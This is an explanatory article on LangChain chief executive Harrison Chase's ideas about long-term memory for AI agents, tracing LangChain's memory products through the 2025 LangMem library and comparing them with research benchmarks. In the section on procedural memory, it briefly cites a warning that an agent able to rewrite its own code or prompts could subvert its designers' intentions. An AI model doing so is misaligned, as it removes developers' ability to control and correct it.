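# Harrison Chase on memory for AI agents, and the LangMem library

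## Why agents forget, and LangChain's first attempts at memory (2023 to early 2024)

Harrison Chase is co-founder and chief executive of LangChain, which makes software for building applications on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The company grew out of an open-source package whose first code Chase published. It also makes LangGraph, for laying out the steps an agent may take, and LangSmith, for inspecting what an agent did. Chase argues that agents need memory to learn from their users, and that developers should design that memory for each application. LangMem, a library LangChain released in February 2025, implements much of this approach.

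Chase uses "agent" to mean a program in which a language model decides what happens next. In *LangChain's Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*, a 2024 podcast interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia, he contrasted this with a program that always writes a search query, fetches documents and then composes an answer. An agent might skip the search or run three searches. He said memory matters because a model that picks its own steps needs a record of the ones it has already taken.

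### Replaying the conversation

A language model is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Each call gives the same fixed model a text to continue. Chat programs hide this lack of memory by saving all the messages in a conversation and sending the whole list to the model with every new one.

LangChain's *Adding Long Term Memory to OpenGPTs*, a post published under the team's byline on 29 November 2023, starts from this point. OpenAI had just released its Assistants API, which stored the message list for developers, but the model still had to reread the list each time. OpenAI still describes each text request as independent and stateless, and Anthropic tells developers that by default they must send the full history with each request. A newer beta feature from Anthropic stores a conversation, but only until five minutes after the last request.

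Replay works until the list gets long. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which developers measure in tokens (short words or pieces of words). *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many chat messages fit into common models as of January 2024, assuming about 50 tokens a message and 1,000 tokens of standing instructions. Llama 2 had room for about 60 messages, the original GPT-4 for 140 and GPT-4 Turbo for roughly 2,600. Even when a long history fits, it may distract the model from the part that matters. Sending only the most recent messages keeps the list short, but the program then forgets everything the user said earlier.

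### The favourite fruit

LangChain's post next described searching the old messages and retrieving only the useful ones. The program computes an embedding for each message, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It does the same for the user's new message, finds the stored messages with the closest embeddings, and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model reads. If a user asks what their favourite fruit is, the search should find an earlier message saying that it is blueberries. The post called this "semantic memory", a term that Chase later used for stored facts.

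LangChain saw three flaws in this kind of memory. First, facts often lie across several messages. If the program asks about the user's favourite fruit and the user types only "Blueberries", neither message states the preference on its own, so the search has to find both. Second, facts change, but similarity search ignores dates. If the user goes off blueberries, the old message still matches the question just as well. Third, this kind of memory isn't built around any particular idea of what is worth remembering. LangChain thought that might suit a general intelligence but was less good for a narrow product that has to work.

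The most interesting attempt the post knew of was *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Stanford researchers filled Smallville, a simulated village, with characters whose behaviour ChatGPT generated. Each character has a "memory stream", a list of everything it has observed, in plain English. When the character has to act, the program scores every memory and puts the highest-scoring ones into the prompt:

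$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

The researchers scaled each component to run from 0 to 1 and set all three weights to 1. Relevance is embedding similarity, as before. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the memory is created: tidying a room got a 2, asking a crush out on a date an 8. Recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. Before scaling, then, a memory left alone for a day keeps about 89 percent of its recency and one left alone for a week about 43 percent. (LangChain's summary of the paper leaves out importance, but the score turns up again in the company's own product a few months later.)

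The paper's other device is reflection. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, the program shows the model the character's 100 latest memories and asks for the three most salient questions they could answer. It retrieves memories for each question, asks the model for insights that cite their evidence, and stores those insights in the stream as new memories. In the paper's example, a user asks Klaus, a student, to pick one acquaintance to spend an hour with. With only raw observations, Klaus picks Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour he passes most often. With reflection, the stream also holds insights that Klaus and Maria each care about research, and he picks Maria.

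Reflection handles scattered facts by combining several messages into one statement that a search can find. Changing facts are harder to handle, and LangChain judged that recency weighting helped but probably didn't solve the problem. The formula supports this judgment. It measures recency from the last time a memory was retrieved, not from the date of the event, so an outdated preference that keeps matching the user's questions keeps counting as recent. The scheme also doesn't remove an old fact when a new one contradicts it.

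LangChain said the paper did not address generality, which was reasonable given its aim of simulating believable behavior. In the evaluation, one hundred people ranked interview answers by believability, comparing the full system with cut-down versions and with answers written by crowdworkers. The researchers concluded that observation, planning and reflection each contributed critically. A villager can be believable while getting a detail wrong, but that kind of error is unacceptable in a customer-support agent.

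### Three questions and a dungeon master

LangChain generalized from these examples, describing long-term memory as state that a program tracks over time, updates now and then, and works into the prompt. A developer therefore has to decide what state to track, how to update it and how to use it. The table lists these choices for the designs above and for the chatbot that LangChain built to test the scheme.

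| Design | What it tracks | How it updates | How it uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | List of messages | Appends each new message | Puts the list into the prompt |
| Embedding search | Embeddings of messages | Adds new messages after each turn | Puts similar messages into the prompt |
| *Generative Agents* | Observations and reflections | Adds observations as they come, reflections periodically | Puts the highest-scoring memories into the prompt |
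| Dungeon master: character | Description of the player's character | Writes it once, at the start | Always includes it in the prompt |
| Dungeon master: quest | State of the story | May rewrite it every turn | Always includes it in the prompt |

The chatbot plays the dungeon master, the narrator and referee in the role-playing game Dungeons and Dragons. LangChain built it in OpenGPTs, its open-source counterpart to OpenAI's customisable chatbots. It begins by interviewing the player. Once the model judges that it has enough information, it saves a character description, which switches the program from interviewing to storytelling. The description then stays fixed. After every later turn, the model checks whether the state of the quest has changed. If it has, the model writes a new version of the state that replaces the old one entirely.

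In principle, this design avoids all three complaints about embedding search. The program always supplies both texts, so no search can miss half a fact. Overwriting removes stale information, and the memory holds little beyond what a dungeon master needs to know. But anything the model leaves out of a rewrite is permanently lost from the quest memory. The character description also isn't updated during the game, so a character who loses an arm is still described as having two. LangChain conceded that the prompt for updating the quest needed more work.

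LangChain argued more broadly in the post that most applications needing long-term memory would do better with a memory built for them. It said it had found this in practice, but the post's only evidence is the one chatbot, with no measurements. LangChain also sells tools for building custom agents, so it has an interest in the claim. Still, the reasoning holds up fairly well for a game with two things to remember. It is less clear what developers should do for most general assistants, where nobody can say in advance what will matter.

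### March 2024: the talk and the journal

Chase discussed memory under his own name on 20 March 2024 in San Francisco, at a meeting of about 100 founders and researchers described in Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2024* (2024). His short talk, *What's next for AI agents ft. LangChain's Harrison Chase*, covered planning, user experience and memory. In *Planning for Agents*, Chase (2024) later called all three limitations of agents. He was more tentative in the talk, saying he had questions but no answers. Models could not yet plan reliably over many steps, and he wondered whether the prompting tricks developers used to compensate were "short-term hacks". He also wanted users to be able to rewind an agent and edit what it had done, since an agent that needs constant supervision saves little work.

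He showed two examples of memory. In the first, he corrected a chatbot's tweets in ordinary language until he liked the style, then clicked a thumbs-up. The next time he opened the application, it wrote in that style. He called this procedural memory, one of the human-like types of memory that *Memory for agents* (Chase, 2024) described that October. In the second, a user of a journaling app mentioned going to a cooking class, and the app remembered that the user liked Italian food. Remembering this might not make the agent better at a task, but it makes the experience more personal.

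LangChain released the journaling app to the public eight days later. LangChain's *LangFriend* (2024) explains that the company chose a journal because people write down feelings and insights in one, whereas much of an ordinary chat is greetings. Users wrote entries and could then talk to a companion that drew on them. A "Memories" page listed the main facts the app had extracted, and users could find the many smaller ones through a search box. LangChain called the app a research preview and reported no test of how accurate the memories were. *Memory Hackathon with New Computer, Anthropic, MongoDB and LangChain*, the page for an event that April, says that there was some academic work on memory but not much progress in industry.

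The LangFriend post also distinguished two ways of managing memory, a distinction that recurs in Chase's later writing. In MemGPT, the model itself triggers the use of memory by calling functions. In *Generative Agents*, memory is more of a background process, in which the surrounding code stores, scores and retrieves memories without a request from the model. LangChain put ChatGPT's new memory feature in the first category and TutorGPT, a tutoring program from the startup Plastic Labs, in the second.

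MemGPT borrows its design from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. The context window serves as the fast memory. It holds fixed instructions, a block of notes that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. A database of all past messages and an archive for anything else are kept outside the window. When the window is, for instance, 70 percent full, the program inserts a warning so that the model can save what matters. When the window is full, the program replaces a batch of messages, perhaps half a window's worth, with a summary. The removed messages stay in the database, where the model can search for them.

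Packer and colleagues tested this with questions about earlier conversations. GPT-4 Turbo answered 35.3 percent correctly on its own and 93.4 percent with MemGPT; for GPT-3.5 Turbo the figures were 38.7 and 66.9 percent. The comparison favored MemGPT, because the models on their own saw only a lossy summary of the past conversations, while MemGPT could search the complete record. Each record held only about 60 messages over five sessions, and by the paper's estimate, GPT-4 Turbo's context window could have held forty times that much. The result is good evidence that a searchable record beats a summary, but it doesn't show whether memory functions beat giving the model the full record when it fits.

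Leaving the decision to the model can also cause it to miss facts it has archived, because it won't look for a fact if it has no hint that the fact is there. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such failures tend to be silent, and that finding them takes detailed logs that few systems keep. The approach has spread anyway, and *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) finds the principle of an agent managing its own memory in the memory files of today's coding agents.

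### The hosted LangMem alpha

LangChain's first memory product for developers formed memories in the background. In the LangFriend post, the company said it was starting to work with a few alpha users on a developer API. This was very probably the first LangMem, a hosted service that LangChain's walkthrough, *Intro to LangMem*, describes as in "private alpha". The walkthrough is undated, but its sample output has timestamps from 28 March 2024, the day the LangFriend post appeared.

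A developer sent finished conversations to the service, which extracted memories after about 60 seconds. Before a later reply, the developer's program retrieved relevant memories and added them to the prompt. LangChain's *Memory Types* describes three options. A developer could define a user profile, a single record that the service kept up to date. This was the easiest kind to put into a prompt or show to users for correction. A developer could also specify the format for a growing collection of records, each containing, for example, a preference, the reason for it and the context in which it applied. The service never overwrote these records. For open-ended applications, the service could choose what to keep and store it as short statements such as "user X likes coffee in the morning". These formats brought the idea of application-specific memory into the product by letting developers either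 specify what mattered or leave that decision to the service.

The output clearly shows the influence of *Generative Agents*, as each retrieved memory has a score for recency, importance and relevance. In the walkthrough, a search of the user Jimmy's memories for stickball, a street game, ranks a memory of meeting a friend through the game above one of playing it in the park. The park memory is more relevant, at 0.995 against 0.67, but the friend memory has the top importance score, and the order fits an unweighted sum of the three scores.

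The walkthrough also contains mistakes. Jimmy's profile gives his preferred name as Johnny, the name of the person he was talking to. One memory dates the stickball to 1979 and another to 1980, because Jimmy gave one year and someone else in the chat disputed it. LangChain had worried in November about facts that change, yet its own service stored both years, and a developer who retrieved one would have had no sign of the other.

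The alpha's entry on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, describes the software as "very much not maintained" (*The langmem alpha SDK*). LangChain reused the name for its February 2025 library, which it says builds on the hosted service (*LangMem SDK for agent long-term memory*).

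## Chase's October 2024 essay: three types of memory, designed for each application

LangChain's next memory product did less for the developer. On 8 October 2024 the company added long-term memory to LangGraph, which could already save the state of a single conversation. LangChain's *Launching Long-Term Memory Support in LangGraph* (2024) describes the addition as, at its core, "just" a document store that an agent could use across conversations.

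Each memory is a JSON document, a piece of text divided into named fields. The developer's program can store a document, retrieve it, or search for it by its contents. Every document has a key, like a file name, and a namespace, like a folder. If each user has their own namespace, the program can search one person's memories without searching anyone else's.

Unlike the hosted LangMem alpha, the store doesn't pick out what is worth remembering. The team said a year of work with customers had convinced it that no single design suits every application, and that most agent-memory products were "too high-level". Developers could build something more elaborate on top of the store, as LangChain did with the LangMem library in 2025.

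### Why memory depends on the application

Chase published *Memory for agents* eleven days later. He compared an agent without memory to a coworker who never remembers what you told them, and argued that what an agent should remember depends on the application. Replit's coding agent might remember which Python libraries a user likes. Unify's research agent might remember the industries of the companies a user is looking into. How an agent gathers memories may also differ, since users give feedback in different ways in each interface. He concluded that developers should have low-level control over memory, and said this view had guided much of the store's design.

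Chase's two examples illustrate what such agents "may" remember, and he didn't report how either product worked. They also differ more in content than in mechanism, so one program could fill both memories if the developer gave it a different list of things to look for in each case. The argument therefore works well against a product whose list is fixed, but less well against a shared product that lets developers supply their own.

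### Facts, experiences and rules

Despite this variety, Chase saw three general types of memory, which he took from human psychology. His favorite account of how they apply to agents was CoALA, the framework in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023). CoALA is based partly on Soar, an older AI architecture with separate memories for facts, past behavior and rules. CoALA also has a working memory, which holds what is active in the current step. The program copies long-term memories into working memory as needed and builds the model's input from part of its contents.

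In people, semantic memory includes facts learned in school. Sumers and colleagues define an agent's semantic memory as its knowledge about the world and itself. This can include a read-only source such as Wikipedia and conclusions the agent has written down. Chase saw developers using it mostly for personalization. As with the hosted LangMem alpha, a language model extracts facts from one conversation for use in later ones. The program inserts these facts into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's messages.

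Episodic memory is a person's recall of a particular event. In CoALA, it stores experience from the agent's earlier decision cycles, such as the moves of a past game. Chase wrote that in practice this meant few-shot prompting, in which the program puts a few worked examples into the prompt before the new task. Once the program has collected enough past runs, it can choose different examples for each task.

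Procedural memory lets someone ride a bike. An agent's version consists of the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and the agent's code. Unlike the other two types, it can't start out empty, because an agent needs some code to run. Sumers and colleagues warned that letting an agent write to it is much riskier than letting it write to the others, since the agent could introduce bugs or subvert its designers' intentions.

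Chase knew of few agents, if any, that automatically changed their own weights or code. Some rewrote their own system prompts, which he called the closest practical example, though still relatively uncommon. CoALA defines code changes a little more broadly, counting a change to a prompt template as a change to the agent's code. LangChain's current documentation also lists the prompt as part of procedural memory.

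Chase also gave a rule for choosing between examples (episodic memory) and facts (semantic memory). Episodic memory usually works well if there is a correct way to do something and the agent has done it before. Semantic memory is more relevant if there isn't necessarily a right way, or if the agent's tasks are so varied that old examples don't help much. By this rule, an agent that files expense claims should save past claims, and one that suggests restaurants should save what the user likes to eat. But many agents do both kinds of work.

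### One email assistant, three memories

Chase's 2025 course with the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, *Long-Term Agentic Memory with LangGraph*, builds an email assistant that uses all three types of memory. For each incoming email, the assistant first decides whether to ignore it, notify the user or respond. If it decides to respond, a second part of the program handles the email, using tools for writing emails, checking the calendar and scheduling meetings.

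The assistant's semantic memory is a collection of facts about the user and their contacts, which it can search and add to. Its episodic memory is a set of example emails, each with the right sorting decision, which the program adds to the sorting prompt. Its procedural memory is its system prompts, which the program revises in response to feedback.

A memory's type affects when it influences the program. If a user never wants to see newsletters, a developer could save this as a fact about the user, as an example newsletter marked "ignore", or as a line in the sorting instructions. The instruction applies to every email, but the example helps only if the program retrieves it, probably because a similar email has arrived. The fact might have no effect, because in the code from the course *Long-Term Agentic Memory With LangGraph*, as reproduced in a student's notes, only the part that writes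 replies can search the saved facts, and it runs after the sorting.

### When to save a memory

Chase described two times when an agent can update its memory. An update "in the hot path" happens while the agent is working on its answer. For example, if a user mentions that they have moved from Boston to Denver, the agent calls a tool to save the new city and then replies. The memory is available immediately, and the application can tell the user about it. But the user may wait longer for a reply, and the developer has to mix the memory code with the rest of the agent's code. According to LangChain's documentation, the agent must also manage memory alongside its other work, which may affect the number and quality of the memories it saves.

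A separate process can update memory "in the background", during or after the conversation. This adds no delay to the reply and keeps the memory code separate. However, if the user opens a second conversation before the process has run, the agent's memory still lists Boston as their home. The developer also has to decide when to run the process. Common choices are after a set delay that restarts whenever something new happens, on a fixed schedule, or when a user asks.

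Chase's third route was user feedback, which he considered particularly relevant to episodic memory. If a user marks an interaction as good, the program can save it and recall it later, so the rating both triggers the save and filters for quality. How well this works depends on whether past runs are useful examples and whether users can tell good runs from bad ones.

### Do saved runs make agents better?

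The essay contains no measurements, but LangChain had published a relevant case study that May by Devin Stein, chief executive of Dosu, whose agent handles routine requests for software teams. *How Dosu Used LangSmith to Achieve a 30% Accuracy Improvement* (Stein, 2024) describes how the agent learned to label tickets. The label "enhancement" meant a completely new feature or integration at LangChain, but at Dosu it meant an improvement to something that already existed. This is a better argument for tailored memory than the Replit and Unify examples, because a memory that suits one organization would produce errors at the other.

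When a user added a label Dosu had missed or removed a wrong one, Dosu saved the correction under that user's organization. For each new ticket, it searched the organization's recent examples for similar cases and put the best matches into the prompt. Stein reported that accuracy rose by "over 30%" in the first month or so. He gave no starting accuracy, number of tickets or comparison group, and didn't say whether he meant percentage points or a relative gain. Chase's example was an interaction that the user had approved, but Dosu learned from corrections, which provide the right answer instead of only confirming that the agent's own answer was acceptable.

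Later experiments come closer to Chase's proposal. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian gave an agent a few examples written by people and let it practice. The program saved successful runs, discarded failures, and retrieved the most similar saved runs at every step of a new task. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, success rose from 73 to 89 percent on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, from 55 to 64 percent on Wordcraft, a game about combining elements, and from 75 to 79 percent on a test of database queries. Most of the gain came from the first quarter of the practice tasks. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025), Gupta, Singh and colleagues also found that showing agents solutions to similar tasks made them more successful and reliable.

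Even a successful run can be a bad example, because an agent sometimes succeeds despite a poor decision along the way. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore scored each saved run $\tau$ by what happened when the agent reused it:

$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i \, f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)}$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeded at task $i$ and 0 if it failed, and $f_i(\tau)$ is the number of times it retrieved run $\tau$ during that task. A run that the agent retrieved four times in a task it completed and once in a task it failed would score 0.8. Keeping only the best-scoring run for each practice task raised success on Wordcraft from 64 to 72 percent but made little difference on ALFWorld.

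In these games the program knows for certain whether the agent has won. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens with weaker filters or none. It used one agent that answers questions about health records (EHRAgent), one that plans a car's path (AgentDriver) and one that identifies attacks in network traffic (CIC-IoT), each starting with a small set of examples. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under four rules for adding new runs.

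| Runs added to memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| All | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Those a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Those that pass a check against the known answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

An agent that saved everything did worse than one that saved nothing. The researchers found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent tends to produce a similar output, so it copies mistakes as readily as good work. If the program then saves the new run, it stores the mistake a second time.

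The check against known answers stood in for human review, and real users would be less accurate. A clinician can see that a reply is badly written, but may not notice that a plausible number came from the wrong database column. Thumbs-up ratings would probably work best for things users can judge themselves, such as the style of a tweet.

Feedback can also help determine which records a program deletes, though Chase didn't discuss this. When Xiong and colleagues removed records that had tended to produce poor results when reused, EHRAgent's accuracy rose from about 39 to 43 percent with the strict check. With the language model as judge, the same method lowered the CIC-IoT agent's accuracy from about 61 to 53 percent.

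However, deleting a bad memory may not remove the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that turn their past runs into general rules. If an agent follows a mistaken rule, the record of that run contains the mistake, and the agent may infer the rule again after someone deletes it. The researchers found links between earlier and later flawed rules that fit this account, but they didn't establish that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

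They also compared several kinds of memory, using three models and three sets of tasks. Agents that reused records of past runs succeeded 53.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 49.0 percent for agents that used stored rules and summaries and 49.3 percent for agents that used both. A standard agent with no memory of earlier tasks averaged about 41 percent. The best design reached 59.9 percent. It kept the past runs, wrote new guidance from them when earlier results suggested this would help, and discarded the guidance after each task. These results support Chase's use of past runs as examples, but suggest that developers should be careful about letting an agent store the lessons it draws from them.

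### Three kinds of memory, or three labels?

LangGraph's store holds facts, examples and instructions as JSON documents, and the model receives them all as text in its prompt. The course's email assistant has one tool for saving all types of memory. According to the student's notes, the assistant uses this tool to record details about contacts, the user's profile and its own instructions, changing only the last part of the namespace.

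In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe that today's agents often store different types of memory as the same kind of object, "distinguished only by a tag". Soar kept its types of memory separate, but nothing in a typical language-model agent prevents a newly learned procedure from overwriting a fact. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) similarly criticizes CoALA for having no separate rules for updating or forgetting facts and experiences. A research finding should stand until better evidence replaces it, while the memory that a user corrected the agent yesterday should fade unless it leads to a lasting change in behavior.

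It is also unclear when one type becomes another. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* gives the example of an agent that handles product returns. Each request is an episode, but after hundreds of them the agent might conclude that customers who received damaged items within seven days qualify for express replacement, which is a general fact. Developers usually manage this step with hand-written rules or periodic summaries by a language model, and the survey describes both as fragile.

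The scheme can still be useful even if its types don't match real divisions in memory. LangChain concedes in its documentation that the analogy with human memory "isn't perfect". *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) argues that distinguishing what an agent has done from what it knows how to do is useful for design, even if the two are less sharply separated in biology.

The main practical argument is that the types fail in different ways. According to Ding and colleagues, records of events pile up and fill with noise, facts go out of date or contradict each other, and an agent may repeat a procedure after the conditions that made it work have changed. A developer who knows a memory's type can decide whether to prune it, replace it or test it again before use. *Learning to Remember* (2026) attributes many memory failures to systems that combine the types in a single store or summary.

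*ENGRAM* (2025) tests separate memory stores against a merged one. Its memory system for chatbots scored 77.55 percent on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, with three separate stores and 46.56 percent with one merged store. The merged store also did worse than the episodic store alone (66.60 percent) and the procedural store alone (55.06 percent). Merging shouldn't remove any information, so much of the loss probably came from how the system searched the combined store.

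The comparison by Wang and colleagues is more convincing on this point, although they weren't testing Chase's categories. Their agents did worse with stored rules than with records of past runs in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. Both kinds of memory came from the agents' own experience and reached the model as text, so the form in which experience is stored seems to matter.

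## The LangMem library of 2025: how it works and how it performs

LangGraph's store could save and find memories, but developers still had to write the code that decided what to save. The LangMem library, which LangChain launched in February 2025, supplies that code. *LangChain Introduces LangMem SDK for Enhanced AI Memory Management* (Anderson, 2025) reported the launch on February 20. According to LangChain's release note, *LangMem SDK for long-term agent memory*, LangMem creates, updates and retrieves memories, and LangGraph stores them. Developers can also use LangMem's core functions with other storage systems. Chase used the library in his email-assistant course.

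### From a conversation to a list of memories

LangMem's basic function, `create_memory_manager`, builds a memory manager, which is code that calls a language model. The developer's program gives the manager a conversation and any existing memories. The model's output specifies what to add, change or remove, and the manager returns the resulting memories. In an example from LangChain's *Memory API Reference*, a user says they prefer dark mode in all their apps, and the manager returns a memory of that preference. Later the user complains that dark mode hurts their eyes. The program passes in the new conversation and the old memory, so the manager can revise the preference instead of adding a second one.

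Developers can tell the manager in ordinary language what to look for. They can also supply a schema, a list of fields that every memory must have. With the fields "category", "preference" and "context", the dark-mode memory becomes a small record that other code can read. LangMem uses schemas to put Chase's argument for application-specific memory into practice. Schemas also support the objection that one shared program can serve very different agents.

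This basic manager saves nothing, so the developer's program has to store whatever it returns. A second function, `create_memory_store_manager`, builds a manager that works directly with LangGraph's store. It searches for memories similar to the new messages, shows them to the model with the conversation, and writes the changes back. By default it retrieves up to five memories, and the model can correct an old memory only if the search has found it. The store manager can also delete memories by default, whereas the basic manager can't unless the developer allows it.

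A manager can run before the agent finishes its turn, but LangChain expects most real applications to run it in the background. A component called `ReflectionExecutor` handles background runs on a separate thread or server. The developer can add a delay so that a burst of messages leads to one update instead of several.

For updates in the hot path, LangMem gives the agent two tools to call itself, one for saving and changing memories and one for searching them. In an example on PyPI's *LangMem* page, a user asks the agent to remember a preference for dark mode and later asks about their "lighting preferences". The agent has to decide to save the preference and later to search for it, and it can fail at either step.

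### Profiles, collections and namespaces

Like the hosted alpha, LangMem can keep a single profile or a collection of separate memories. Updating a profile replaces outdated details, such as the user's old city, but a profile has no place for facts the developer didn't anticipate. LangChain warns in its documentation that updates can become error-prone as a profile grows, because the model has to rewrite the whole document or produce a correct patch. The company suggests splitting a large profile into several documents, or forcing the model's output to fit the schema.

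A collection can store unexpected facts, and adding one doesn't put the others at risk. But the program has to find the right memories when it needs them and notice when a new one contradicts an old one.

By default, the store manager gives each user a separate namespace. In its launch post, LangChain says developers can also share memories across a team, or let an agent learn general procedures from all its users. A support agent could then reuse a fix it worked out with an earlier customer. Sharing facts is riskier, since the agent might repeat one customer's details to another. The namespace in the PyPI example is just the word "memories". If a developer copied it unchanged into a product with many users, all of them would share the same memories.

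### Alice, Bob and the ML team

The launch post's example of semantic memory shows why updating facts is hard. The first message says that Alice manages the machine learning (ML) team and mentors Bob, who is also on the team. The memory manager stores this as one memory. The next message says that Bob now leads the ML team and the natural language processing (NLP) project. In the printed result, the manager has added the news about Bob and left the memory about Alice unchanged. The default settings allowed it to change that memory but not delete it.

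An agent that retrieves both memories might work out from the word "now" that Bob is in charge, but one that retrieves only the older memory will name Alice.

It isn't obvious what the memory manager should have done, though. The second message doesn't mention Alice. She may have left, or she may still manage the people while Bob leads the technical work. Deleting the memory about her would discard the fact that she mentors Bob, which could still be true. A careful editor would probably keep that fact and mark her job as uncertain.

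No simple rule covers such cases. A team often has one leader, so information about a new leader usually replaces the old fact. But if Alice speaks French and new information shows that Bob does too, both facts should be kept. The model has to distinguish between these kinds of facts and identify when two differently worded memories concern the same thing.

### Turning feedback into instructions

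LangMem handles procedural memory by rewriting the agent's prompt. The developer gives the prompt optimizer the current prompt and some past conversations with feedback, such as a score or a comment. A model looks for patterns in what went well or badly and proposes new instructions. LangChain describes three methods:

- `prompt_memory` studies the conversations and writes the new prompt in a single step.
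- `gradient` separates the work into criticizing the conversations and then proposing changes. The name comes from the training of neural networks, where a gradient shows how to adjust the weights to reduce error. Here the "gradient" is a written criticism.
- `metaprompt` gives the model extra time to reflect on the conversations before it proposes an update.

The launch post demonstrates `metaprompt` on an agent whose prompt says it is a planetary science expert. A user asks about Mars, gets a general answer and replies that they wanted more about its moons. The developer scores the conversation 0.5 and comments that the answer missed key information about moons. The optimized prompt printed in the post instructs a "helpful assistant" to explain astronomy clearly, with real-world examples and visual references. It no longer describes the agent as a planetary science expert. It also doesn't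 mention moons or tell the agent to ask what the user wants to know, though the feedback could support either change.

The printed prompt may be only an illustration, but a developer could easily approve it without noticing that it doesn't address the complaint. The optimizer in this example also has no other conversations to test the proposed prompt on, so the developer would have to test it separately.

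LangChain had run such tests a few weeks earlier. Maniar and Fu-Hinthorn (2025), in *Exploring Prompt Optimization*, used GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to improve prompts for a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. They chose five tasks:

- sending support emails to the right one of three people
- doing the same with ten people
- sorting emails by fairly obvious rules into ones to ignore, answer or bring to the user's attention
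- sorting them by the odd preferences of an invented tech mogul
- solving math problems and answering in a language that depended on the topic, such as Korean for sports and German for cooking, without being told this rule

They compared four ways of rewriting the prompt against simply adding up to 50 worked examples to it. Two of the four resemble LangMem's `metaprompt` and `gradient`. A third is an evolutionary method, which creates many variants of a prompt and keeps the best. For each combination of method and model, they chose the prompt that did best on a development set and averaged its scores over three runs on separate test questions.

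Optimization helped most when the model lacked task-specific knowledge, where it could roughly triple accuracy. o1 never discovered the language rule, but Claude did, with both the evolutionary method and reflection. Even then, GPT-4o-mini got at most 65 percent of the math task right, largely because of reasoning errors that no instruction fixed. On the emails with obvious rules, worked examples did better than any rewritten prompt.

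For most combinations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average extended below zero, so the true effect could have been harmful. With GPT-4o and reflection, the new prompt did worse than the original at choosing among ten people, probably because it fitted the training examples too closely. All five tasks had answers that a program could check, but Maniar and Fu-Hinthorn warned that optimizing against vague or unreliable scores often makes prompts worse, which is a concern for agents that learn from users' ratings.

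They suggested thinking of an optimized prompt as long-term memory that is always "on". This makes it a good place for rules of behavior, but a bad rule there affects every conversation.

### A recipe for episodic memory

At launch, LangMem had no ready-made tools for episodic memory. Instead, LangChain's documentation page *How to Extract Episodic Memories* shows developers how to give the ordinary memory manager a schema with four fields: what happened, what the agent was thinking, what it did and how it turned out. The model fills in these fields afterwards from the conversation, so the "thoughts" are a reconstruction.

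In the example, a user who works with family trees asks what a binary tree is (a data structure in which each item has at most two branches). The assistant explains it as a family in which nobody has more than two children. The user replies that this makes sense, and the manager records a successful explanation.

The version of the recipe that saves to the store generates an answer but passes only the user's question to the memory manager. The printed memory nevertheless describes a successful explanation using a family tree. The model that wrote this memory was given neither the explanation nor the user's reaction, so it must have made them up. The code has a comment about storing the interaction "if successful", but it never checks whether the interaction succeeded.

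A developer using this recipe would need to pass in the answer and test whether it worked. Skipping the test could hurt performance, since Xiong and colleagues found that agents that saved every run did worse than agents that saved none.

### Tests by a competitor and by others

The most widely repeated figures for LangMem come from a competitor. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) compared their company's memory product with LangMem and others on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations that average about 26,000 tokens and 200 questions each. They used LangMem in the hot path with GPT-4o-mini, and another model judged the answers. LangMem got 58.1 percent right and Mem0 got 66.9 percent.

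Most of LangMem's deficit came from questions about time, on which it scored 23.4 percent against Mem0's 55.5. On the other three types of question it trailed by two to five points. One likely reason for the larger gap on time questions is that LangMem stores memories as plain text by default, so a date is kept only if the model writes it down. LangMem also supplied about 127 tokens of memories for each answer, compared with 1,764 for Mem0.

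LangMem's worst result in the paper was for speed. Its median search took 18 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for Mem0, and one search in twenty took about a minute or longer. Chhikara and colleagues concluded that LangMem was impractical for interactive use. But ordinary embedding search over the same conversations took about a quarter of a second, so the extra time probably came from model calls or from how the researchers set LangMem up, rather than from looking up memories. Developers should measure search times in their own application before ruling the library out.

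The model scored 72.9 percent when given the whole conversation, higher than with any memory system, and its median response time was 9.9 seconds. On conversations of this length, LangMem was therefore slower and less accurate than using the full conversation without a long-term memory system.

Other companies and researchers have reused the result. *MemMachine* (2026), a paper on another memory system, takes its LangMem score from Mem0's evaluation, so its comparison isn't a second test of LangMem.

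Two later studies that ran LangMem themselves reached different rankings. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The studies used different questions and models, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| System | Chhikara and colleagues, 2025 | Ding and Wu, 2026 | Murshed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 58.1 | 65.2 | 61.3 or 83.3, depending on the model |
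| Mem0 | 66.9 | 41.5 | 62.7 or 72.0, depending on the release |
| Zep or Graphiti | 66.0 | 62.5 | 59.3 |
| A-MEM | 48.4 | 88.4 | Not tested |
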